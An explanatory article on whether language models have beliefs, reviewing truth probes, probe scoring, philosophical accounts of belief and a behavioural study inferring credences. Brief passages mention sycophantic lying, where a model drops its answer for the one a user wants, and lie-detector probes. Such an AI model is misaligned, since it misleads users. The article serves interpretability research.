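# Whether language models have beliefs: what probing for truth shows

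## Language models, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a sentence. These probes can often separate true sentences from false ones. Some researchers take this as a sign that language models have an internal notion of fact, or even beliefs. Others suspect that the probes detect something that merely correlates with truth in the test sentences. The dispute involves both machine learning experiments and rival philosophical accounts of belief.

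*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same model name. The model gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and the right answer "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses", the most exact answer, had a probability near zero and never appeared in 1,000 sampled replies. The researchers then ran the question through the model again with each candidate answer attached, and applied a probe, which they had trained on other questions, to the resulting internal state. The probe scored "BMW" at 0.024 and "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, and it ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

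Whether Gemma knew the answer all along depends partly on what a probe measures and partly on what counts as a belief.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that many probing studies use, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. In "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), attention can add information about which city the sentence is about to the list for "in".

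Both steps add to the list and leave the earlier contents in the sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the running list for one token. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and usually cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for it. An activation is the list that the model computes for a given token at a given layer. Information flows only forwards through the sentence, so the final token is the one place where an activation can reflect the whole of it, and most truth probes take their input there.

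After the last layer the model rescales the final token's list and multiplies it by a large matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and LN is the rescaling. Given the input "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To generate longer text, the software picks a probable token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

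Developers train these models in two phases. They first feed the network passages from the internet and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next, which produces a base model. Further training turns this into a chat model that acts as an assistant, often by having people rate competing responses and making the preferred ones more likely. Neither phase explicitly trains the network to separate true sentences from false ones in its activations. If the activations separate them anyway, then tracking truth, or some property correlated with it, helped the network predict text or produce responses that raters preferred.

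### How a truth probe is made

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a method that is now common. The researchers take 1,594 labelled sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They run each sentence through the model and record the residual stream at the final token, which is the full stop. For each layer, they fit a classifier to 1,116 of the sentences and test it on the other 478. They then run a harder test on other kinds of sentences: negations, conjunctions, counts of cities, and sums.

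Their classifier is a logistic probe. It subtracts the average training activation $\mu$ from the activation $h$, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that true sentences get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. These weights form a vector in the space of activations, which Poulis and colleagues call the truth direction at that layer.

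There is a simpler way to get such an arrow, which is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{1}{N_{\text{true}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{false}}}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false}} h_j$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) computes it from 200 pairs of prompts, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. To classify a new activation, one projects it onto $d$ and checks whether the result is above or below a threshold, such as the midpoint between the two averages.

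Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. The training data are four statements with invented activations. "Paris is in France" at (4, 1) and "Lima is in Peru" at (2, 3) are true, while "Paris is in Peru" at (1, 0) and "Lima is in France" at (−1, 2) are false. The true pair averages (3, 2) and the false pair (0, 1), so their difference is $d$ = (3, 1). The midpoint, which is also the mean of all four, is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it from the activation for "Paris is in France" gives (2.5, −0.5), so the difference-of-means score is 3 × 2.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 7, and a score above zero counts as true.

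Logistic regression can give a different direction. On these four points, its direction approaches (1, 1) as the researcher relaxes the usual penalty on large weights, because (1, 1) separates the true and false points by the widest margin. The table uses $w$ = (1, 1) and adds two negated sentences that neither probe was trained on.

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
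|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1) | 7 | 0.88 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (2, 3) | 3 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (1, 0) | −3 | 0.12 |
| Lima is in France | false | (−1, 2) | −7 | 0.12 |
| Paris is not in Peru | true | (0, 4) | −2 | 0.73 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (3, −2) | 1 | 0.12 |

Both probes classify all four training statements correctly. On the negated pair, the logistic probe is still right, but the difference-of-means probe gets both sentences wrong. The numbers here are invented, and different ones could have made the difference-of-means probe the better of the two. In real models too, many arrows can separate one set of sentences equally well, and a researcher cannot tell from the training data alone which of them, if any, follows truth on other sentences.

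### Scoring a probe

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the curve as a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the table, the difference-of-means probe has an AUROC of 1 on the plain sentences and 0 on the negated pair, which means that it ranks that pair in the wrong order. In a real model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the plain city sentences at layers 4 to 10 and also got AUROCs close to 0 on the negated versions.

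AUROC depends only on ranking, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it. This matters in the Volvo case, where the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, whether correct or not.

A probe's transfer is how well it works on a different set of statements from the one it was trained on. High accuracy on held-out sentences of the same form is a weak result because they share the training sentences' wording and subject. Transfer tests are more demanding, and their results vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on four types of truth transferred among those types but not to sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer for the one the user seems to want. Format can also matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe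 trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in chat settings, and introduces a variant trained on statements presented as the assistant's own replies.

### The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer

The term "truth probing" covers two kinds of study. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues test for input truth. The researchers give the model a statement to process, and the probe predicts whether the statement is true. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe for output correctness, using right and wrong answers that the model itself had produced.

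Papers often cite the two as evidence for the same thing, but they can succeed for different reasons. Whether a model's answer is right depends on how hard the question was for that model, so a probe could do well by detecting uncertainty without detecting the fact itself. Gekhman and colleagues raise this worry about earlier work and address it by comparing rival answers to a single question, which holds the question's difficulty fixed. Probes may also add little to what the answer's text already shows. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report that when models write free answers, a classifier that uses ten features of the visible text, and has no access to the model's internals, matches or beats the probes in transfer.

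In one of Villuri and colleagues' own experiments, no probe could have distinguished the validity of a conclusion from the correctness of the model's answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model from Alibaba, sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The model always answered YES, so its answer was correct exactly when the conclusion was valid. A logistic probe, tested each time on a logical structure absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

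Most of this apparently hidden knowledge can also be read from the model's output. Villuri and colleagues took the difference between the model's logits for YES and for NO and found that this margin, without any probe, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Every margin was on the YES side of zero, and moving the cut-off, which changes a single number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe's advantage over the margin fell to 0.008.

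The fair comparison for a probe is therefore with the model's output probabilities, since comparing it with the model's words alone can exaggerate how much knowledge is hidden. The probe still does better in the Volvo example, where there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Gekhman and colleagues also asked Gemma whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability it gave to "True" got five right. The probe got all eight. This is a single question picked as an illustration, but the probe also did better than every output-based score across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its average advantage ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma.

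### Information that is present and information that is used

Even a probe that beats every output-based score shows only that the activations contain information about truth. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, an observer could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled. But the pond does not represent the word, and nothing it does next depends on the letters having spelled that word. A probe may likewise recover information that the model does not represent or use, because the researcher picks the labels and trains the decoder.

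To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If shifting its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper as cover instead, that is some evidence that the direction influenced the recommendation. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. A researcher might run "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" through a model that judges each as true or false, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict depends on something in that activation, though not necessarily the part that a probe picks out.

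### Three views of belief

How much these results bear on belief is a philosophical question, on which there are three main positions. Representationalism holds that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. On this view, Gemma might believe that Volvo makes the B58, provided that the state the probe detects helps produce Gemma's output. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four tests for such a state. Interpretationism holds that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour, regardless of its internal workings, so Gemma's many answers about buses and engines would be stronger evidence than any probe result. The sceptical view is that a text predictor has no beliefs, since, as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022, a bare language model fundamentally only predicts sequences.

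## The view that belief is an internal marker of truth

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise how researchers apply representationalism to language models, but they clearly set out its requirements for an internal state. The state must play the right role, carry information, have content that can be true or false, and be able to cause things.

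Herrmann and Levinstein turn this into a testable claim about language models. As it processes text, the model would tag a sentence as true or false, or assign it a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability). It would then use the tag, along with other information it has computed, to compute its output. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly divide the question into whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. In the Volvo example, the probe found a candidate for such a tag, but no evidence that Gemma used it.

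Herrmann and Levinstein call it a live hypothesis that language models have such a tag, but they don't claim that any existing model does. They accept that if no representation passes their tests, describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

### Why betting works for people and not for models

Decision theorists can measure a person's beliefs without any access to her brain. Suppose they offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if her train is late. If she picks the bet on rain, she presumably thinks rain more likely. To get a number, they can pay her for a forecast. Under the Brier score, the rule that Herrmann and Levinstein use as their example, someone who announces a credence of $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim turns out true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it turns out false. If her real credence is $p$, her expected payment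 is

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2] \;=\; 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it lowers her expected winnings unless $x = p$. With a credence of 0.7, she expects 79 cents for announcing 0.7 and 70 cents for announcing certainty. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if, as here, only an honest report maximises expected winnings.

A language model can't collect the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. A researcher could still compute the Brier score of the probabilities the model reports. That would measure their accuracy but give the model no reason to report what it believes. A developer could train the model with the score as its reward, but training changes the model, so its later reports might not reflect the credences it started with.

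Other behavioural methods have a related problem. Decision theorists' representation theorems show how to reconstruct a person's credences and desires from her preferences, provided that the preferences are orderly enough. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is unclear whether a language model has preferences at all. They also describe its behaviour as very limited, since it has no body, does no long-term planning and only outputs probabilities over tokens. The point about limited behaviour was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers beliefs from models' responses in medical screening, games of Werewolf and forecasting.

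Researchers have far better access to a model than to a brain. They can read every activation and weight, and change a single number to see how it affects the output. They can also start each run from the same state, whereas a person who is asked a question twice may remember the first time. This access is a reason to look for evidence of belief inside the model. But Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, and that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs long before anyone could scan a brain.

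### Accuracy

Suppose a researcher has found a candidate for the tag and a probe that reads it. The candidate passes the accuracy test if the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the tag is a credence, it should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule.

Herrmann and Levinstein want a model's beliefs to be mostly true because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. A model might answer geography questions well because it tracks where cities are. If its supposed beliefs about cities were mostly false and it still answered well, something else would explain its performance, and there would be little point in calling the internal marker a belief. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since a model trained entirely on falsehoods might reasonably believe them.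 They rejected this version because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

The test also depends on asking simple questions first. Someone trying to interpret a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether there are chairs in the room before moving on to monetary policy. Similarly, a tag passes if the probe reliably reads "true" for sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "false" for sentences like "Penguins can fly", and fails if the readings are no better than chance.

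The test's main weakness is that it uses only settled facts. The true sentences are then usually also the ones that are easy to verify online, that most Westerners believe and that the scientific community accepts, and a probe could be detecting any of these properties. Harder questions might separate them, such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, but researchers can't use those because they have no agreed answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) selected their probes for accuracy alone and got impressive scores. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* summarises Herrmann and Levinstein's retest of the method on LLaMA 30B, a Meta model. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences.

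### Coherence

A coherent tag is consistent. A true-or-false tag shouldn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and a credence should roughly obey the rules of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask that the tag be rich, meaning that it covers logical combinations of sentences. A probe that reads the model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the sentence that joins them with "and".

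In the invented example from the previous section, the logistic probe's outputs are coherent for one pair of sentences but not for the other. It gave "Paris is in France" 0.88 and "Paris is not in France" 0.12, which sum to 1, as they should. But it gave "Paris is in Peru" 0.12 and "Paris is not in Peru" 0.73, which sum to only 0.85. The difference-of-means probe did worse, classifying both Peru sentences as false. Differently worded sentences that describe the same arrangement, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should also get the same credence.

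Many theories of belief require something like coherence among beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that isolated attitudes that don't fit together would not be beliefs. Coherence also matters in practice, because if a probe gives a high score to "Seven is larger than two" and a low score to "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", a researcher can't tell what the model believes about the two numbers.

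Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. Burns and colleagues (2022) used this idea to train probes without truth labels. Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile, which they attribute to too many things besides belief being coherent. The sentences that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories are fairly coherent, for example, so a probe that tracked truth in the stories could pass by giving "Holmes lives in Baker Street" a high score and its negation a low one. The accuracy test would catch that probe, but on the usual datasets it would not catch one that tracked what is both true and easy to verify.

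### Uniformity

Uniformity is the requirement that the representation of truth, and the method of decoding it, stay the same across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of companies that use language models to interview job candidates and want to know the real reasons for a recommendation. A probe that worked only on the locations of cities would not help them. The representation would meet this requirement if a single direction in activation space marked truth for statements about both cities and plants. It would fail if the two subjects had directions almost at right angles, or if one direction marked truth for cities and falsehood for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein say existing experiments provide weak evidence of failure, since the direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

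A marker that worked the same way on every topic would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions where the accuracy test can't be used because nobody knows the answer. But such a marker might track something other than truth, such as how often people assert a sentence, and still work equally well for sentences about plants and sentences about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they require uniformity partly for convenience. A model might track truth with one mechanism for geography and another for arithmetic, and rely on both. They grant that it would then have beliefs in some sense, though without a single belief-like representation. But they argue that saying the model represents truth would be of little use to researchers who didn't know where to look for the next belief.

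Whether a marker counts as uniform therefore depends on the researchers' tools. Probes for logically complex sentences seem to work better at later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates "A" and "B" before it evaluates "A and B". A researcher using a simple probe at one layer would see a lack of uniformity, but with a theory that predicted the right layer for each sentence, the same pattern could count as uniform.

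A model could therefore go from failing the uniformity test to passing it without any change to its weights, because somebody had invented a better decoder. This is awkward for a view that locates belief inside the system. A representationalist can avoid the problem by treating uniformity as a condition for measuring beliefs and keeping only the other three tests as conditions for having them.

### Use

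A tag could be accurate, coherent and uniform even if the model never used it. The use test requires the tag to help determine the output in the way a belief would. This follows the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action.

The umbrella case in the previous section is a test of this kind. In another example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a user who wants to save money is choosing between two similar record players, one at $50 and one at $75. If pushing the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the $75 player "because it is cheaper", that is evidence that the model uses the marker. In a more direct test, researchers ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true or false and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" before and after changing the activation in this way.

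It is harder to establish that a model uses the tag as a belief. Use is easier to test in the case of grammar. If researchers edit the representation of "People" from plural to singular, they know that the predicted next word should change from "are" to "is". A belief has no such fixed effect, because its effects depend on what the system is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs, but they will give the user different answers. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a general tendency for performance to worsen when the tag is made less accurate. They concede that nobody yet has comprehensive tests for this, because nobody understands a model's overall algorithm. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the evidence on use unclear.

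Whether a model uses a direction is therefore a weak test of belief on its own. Many kinds of damage make a model perform worse, whether or not they affect anything like a belief. And a direction that only raised the probability of the word "True" would pass the Paris test without representing anything about Paris.

A tag can meet each of the four requirements to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein give no threshold for meeting them, and no rule for weighing a good result on one requirement against a poor result on another. They point out that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and it is still useful to talk about them. So the tests can show that one representation is more belief-like than another, but they don't establish a point at which a model starts to have beliefs.

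### Error and change over time

Harding (2023) had already asked when a probe has found a representation of a grammatical property, such as being the subject of a sentence. She proposed three conditions, which she calls information, use and misrepresentation. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property. The last condition helps distinguish a representation from a mere trace. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't misrepresent it when a drought year leaves no ring.

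Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion to their accuracy criterion, and her use criterion to their own. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no general counterpart on her list. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant in the case of truth, because any tag for truth could mark a false sentence as true and the test for use already involves switching tags.

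In practice, it is difficult to tell a mistaken belief from a mistaken probe. If a probe classifies "Lima is in France" as true, the error could be the model's or the probe's. Herrmann and Levinstein propose testing the method first on facts that the model very likely has right, and only then looking for systematic errors. This works only if the probe remains reliable where the model is wrong, which accuracy on easy facts can't guarantee.

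None of the four tests covers how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another. On the standard Bayesian view, a person who starts with credences $P_0$ and learns $E$, and nothing stronger, should end up with

$$P_1(A) = P_0(A \mid E)$$

When someone learns that $E$ is true, her new credence in $A$ should equal the credence she previously gave to $A$ on the assumption that $E$ was true. A model's beliefs could change during training, as its weights change, or within a conversation, as it reads what the user writes. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to impose any requirement on changes during training. Within a conversation, they think it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information, but they leave the question open, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about consistency at a single time.

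### The four tests applied to attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four tests to language models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel, each moving its own selection of information between tokens, so researchers can probe one head's contribution separately from the rest of the residual stream.

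On accuracy, large models showed strong sensitivity to truth. On use, steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The researchers found only moderate coherence when they tested probes across datasets and used calibrated probes. A calibrated probe's probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the sentences it scores at 0.7 are true. Without calibration, the scores for a sentence and its negation might sum to 0.85 instead of 1 merely because of the probe's scale.

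The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can have attitudes such as belief. One such account is minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

A probe trained on mixed data will pick up whatever its datasets have in common, so the uniformity result shows that a shared direction exists, but not that the model itself relies on one marker of truth for every subject. Showing that steering changes behaviour is also weaker evidence than showing that it changes behaviour in a way that fits a belief. Moderate coherence is hard to interpret without a threshold for how coherent beliefs must be. Someone who thinks, as Davidson did, that beliefs must form a largely consistent system could read the same results as evidence against belief.

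### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could satisfy tests like these without being a belief. Their main example is acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer preparing a case may accept that her client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behaviour, occur across many subjects and have to fit together to some extent.

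Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A lawyer might assume in court that her client is innocent but still refuse to lend him money. Suppose an operator instructs a model to assume that a shop closes at six, and a probe then classifies "the shop closes at six" as true. The model may believe this or may only be assuming it, and a probe trained only on sentences labelled true or false is not designed to distinguish the two.

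The same difficulty arises if beliefs are fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones, because a probe used on only one kind of prompt would miss the others. Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In work on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, results differed greatly depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. The label "true" might likewise stand in for "widely believed by experts". Friedman and Duede want researchers to observe behaviour across many settings, with varied evidence and stakes, and combine this with internal methods.

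A representationalist can accept much of this objection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that behavioural evidence is much more limited for models than for people, while we have perfect access to models' internals, so it makes sense to begin there. Herrmann and Levinstein's use test also requires the tag to affect the output, so they never proposed to identify beliefs from activations alone. The objection is therefore strongest against studies that train an accurate probe and test nothing further.

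Researchers could also vary the context while they read the probe. They might place "the shop closes at six" in prompts that give better or worse evidence for it, and in others that raise or lower the stakes of being wrong. A tag that changed with the evidence but not with the stakes would look like a belief, while one that changed with the stakes would look more like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself, which is an objection more to current practice than to the idea. If a model changes its answer when the stakes rise, a probe might also show whether it has revised its belief or has only become less willing to act on it, which its behaviour may not show. But none of the four tests requires a tag to respond to evidence and stay steady when the stakes change, so a representationalist who gives this reply has to add a fifth.

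## The view that belief is a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes this definition from Goldstein and Lederman (2025). Interpretationists therefore don't look for a marker of truth inside the model. The view comes from the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett wrote in 1981 that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", so he meant this literally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which quotes him, finds little difference except emphasis between this view and dispositionalism, on which believing something means tending to act as if it were so. On both views, what a system believes depends on how it would act across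 many circumstances, including ones that never arise.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain that interpretationism requires no internal correlate for each belief, only patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole. A perfect truth probe would therefore not show that a model has beliefs, because the model might still behave too erratically for anyone to interpret. The model could also have beliefs even if every probe failed, provided that its behaviour made sense. An interpretationist can still use a probe to help predict what the model will do in untested situations.

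In the Volvo case, an interpretationist would ask what else Gemma does, because its answers to one question aren't enough to settle what it believes. For example, it would help to know which company's dealers Gemma recommends to someone who needs parts for a B58 bus.

On this view, whether a language model has beliefs depends largely on what counts as predicting its behaviour "well enough". Lederman and Mahowald compare a person with a falling apple. A few beliefs and desires explain a great many of the person's actions, but saying that the apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the explanation from gravity. Where language models fall between these two cases is an empirical question.

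### Inferring a belief from sixteen answers

Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, wrote *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to answer this question. They gave models cases that each had one unknown yes-or-no fact. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's details, such as age and salt intake, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. The rest came from social-science survey experiments, and the unknown was whether the average response was higher in condition A than in condition B.

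Each setting had 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case in separate prompts. In three questions, they asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, on a five-point scale, and as a choice among five ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. Four included a probability threshold for acting, four included how bad the two possible errors were relative to each other, and four included a bet.

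The researchers chose the figures so that the three framings should lead to the same decisions. An instruction to screen anyone with at least a 33.3% chance of disease is equivalent to saying that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person, or to offering a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. The table works this out for two degrees of belief.

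| Framing | Belief of 40% | Belief of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the chance is at least 33.3% | 40% is above the threshold, so screen | 30% is below it, so don't screen |
| A missed case costs 2, a needless screening costs 1 | Expected cost is 0.8 without screening and 0.6 with it, so screen | Expected cost is 0.6 without screening and 0.7 with it, so don't screen |
| Gain 2 if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | Expected gain of 0.2, so accept | Expected loss of 0.1, so decline |

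A ratio of $r$ to 1 gives a threshold of $1/(r+1)$, so the experiment's ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19 give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Because the 16 answers about a patient come from separate runs, they need not fit together. If the model acts as though it has a belief about the patient, a single number should account for all of them. Smolin and Wilder call this number $z$. It lies between 0 and 1, and they infer it from the answers. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

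$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $a=1$ means that the model decides to act. They fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each question and require $\beta$ to be positive, so that a higher $z$ always makes acting more likely. Together, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fix the cut-off, which is the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and $\beta$ controls how sharply its behaviour changes there.

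With $\alpha=1.39$ and $\beta=2$, for example, the cut-off is one third. The model acts 80% of the time when $z$ is 0.5 and 20% when $z$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 10 and the cut-off stays the same, these figures become 99.9% and 0.1%, which is close to a strict rule. So that $z$ can be read as a probability, Smolin and Wilder also assume that the probabilities a model states are spread around $z$ itself.

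Without these restrictions, anyone could attribute a "belief" to anything, because a single number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough.

### How much one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. Outside researchers can't probe Terra, but they can study its behaviour. After fitting the curves for each model, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, estimated $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers.

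They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, and with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for those no better than the average answer. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and $R^2$ between 0.6 and 0.9. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow $z$, but weakly and noisily, while the strongest models came close to acting on a sharp threshold. Giving $z$ a second dimension or allowing more flexible curves barely changed the predictions.

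In a harder test, the researchers fitted the curves on two of the framings and predicted decisions in the remaining one. They could no longer adjust the threshold to suit each question, so they used the one the instructions implied. They also predicted decisions in a setting left out of the fitting, and combined the two tests. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models became much harder to predict.

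This is the study's best evidence for attributing beliefs to an LLM. If we suppose that the LLM has a degree of belief and follows the instructions, we can predict how it responds both to stated costs and to a bet. A statistical model trained only on the LLM's responses to stated costs would have no obvious way to predict its response to a bet.

The experiment also avoids Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about whether language models have preferences. The prompts supply most of the preferences by specifying the penalty for each error or the payoff for each bet. The results are therefore informative about belief but provide little evidence about whether models have preferences of their own.

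For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so there was hardly any need to ask all 16 questions. Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions carried information about the true answer that $z$ had missed. The decisions would carry such information if the model were drawing on something besides the inferred belief. For highly capable models, they carried little.

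### Incoherent answers

The interpretationist's definition assumes a rational believer, and Smolin and Wilder cite several studies that question whether models qualify. Binz and Schulz (2023) and Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) argued that reframing a problem can lead a model to make contradictory choices. Pal and colleagues (2025) argued that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2026) argued that the probabilities models give don't obey the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people are incoherent in all these ways too, so the useful question is how much coherence is needed for prediction.

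Smolin and Wilder's weaker models showed framing effects, often needing a higher $z$ to act when the choice was a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Suppose a model puts an event at 60% and turns down a bet that pays two to one, despite an expected gain of 0.8 points for each point staked. If it regularly bets only when its estimate is at least 70%, an observer who has learned this can still predict its choices. If it accepts and declines such bets haphazardly, attributing a belief to it will not help predict them. Smolin and Wilder found enough regularity to conclude that even less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. They also note that reluctance to bet could be ordinary risk aversion.

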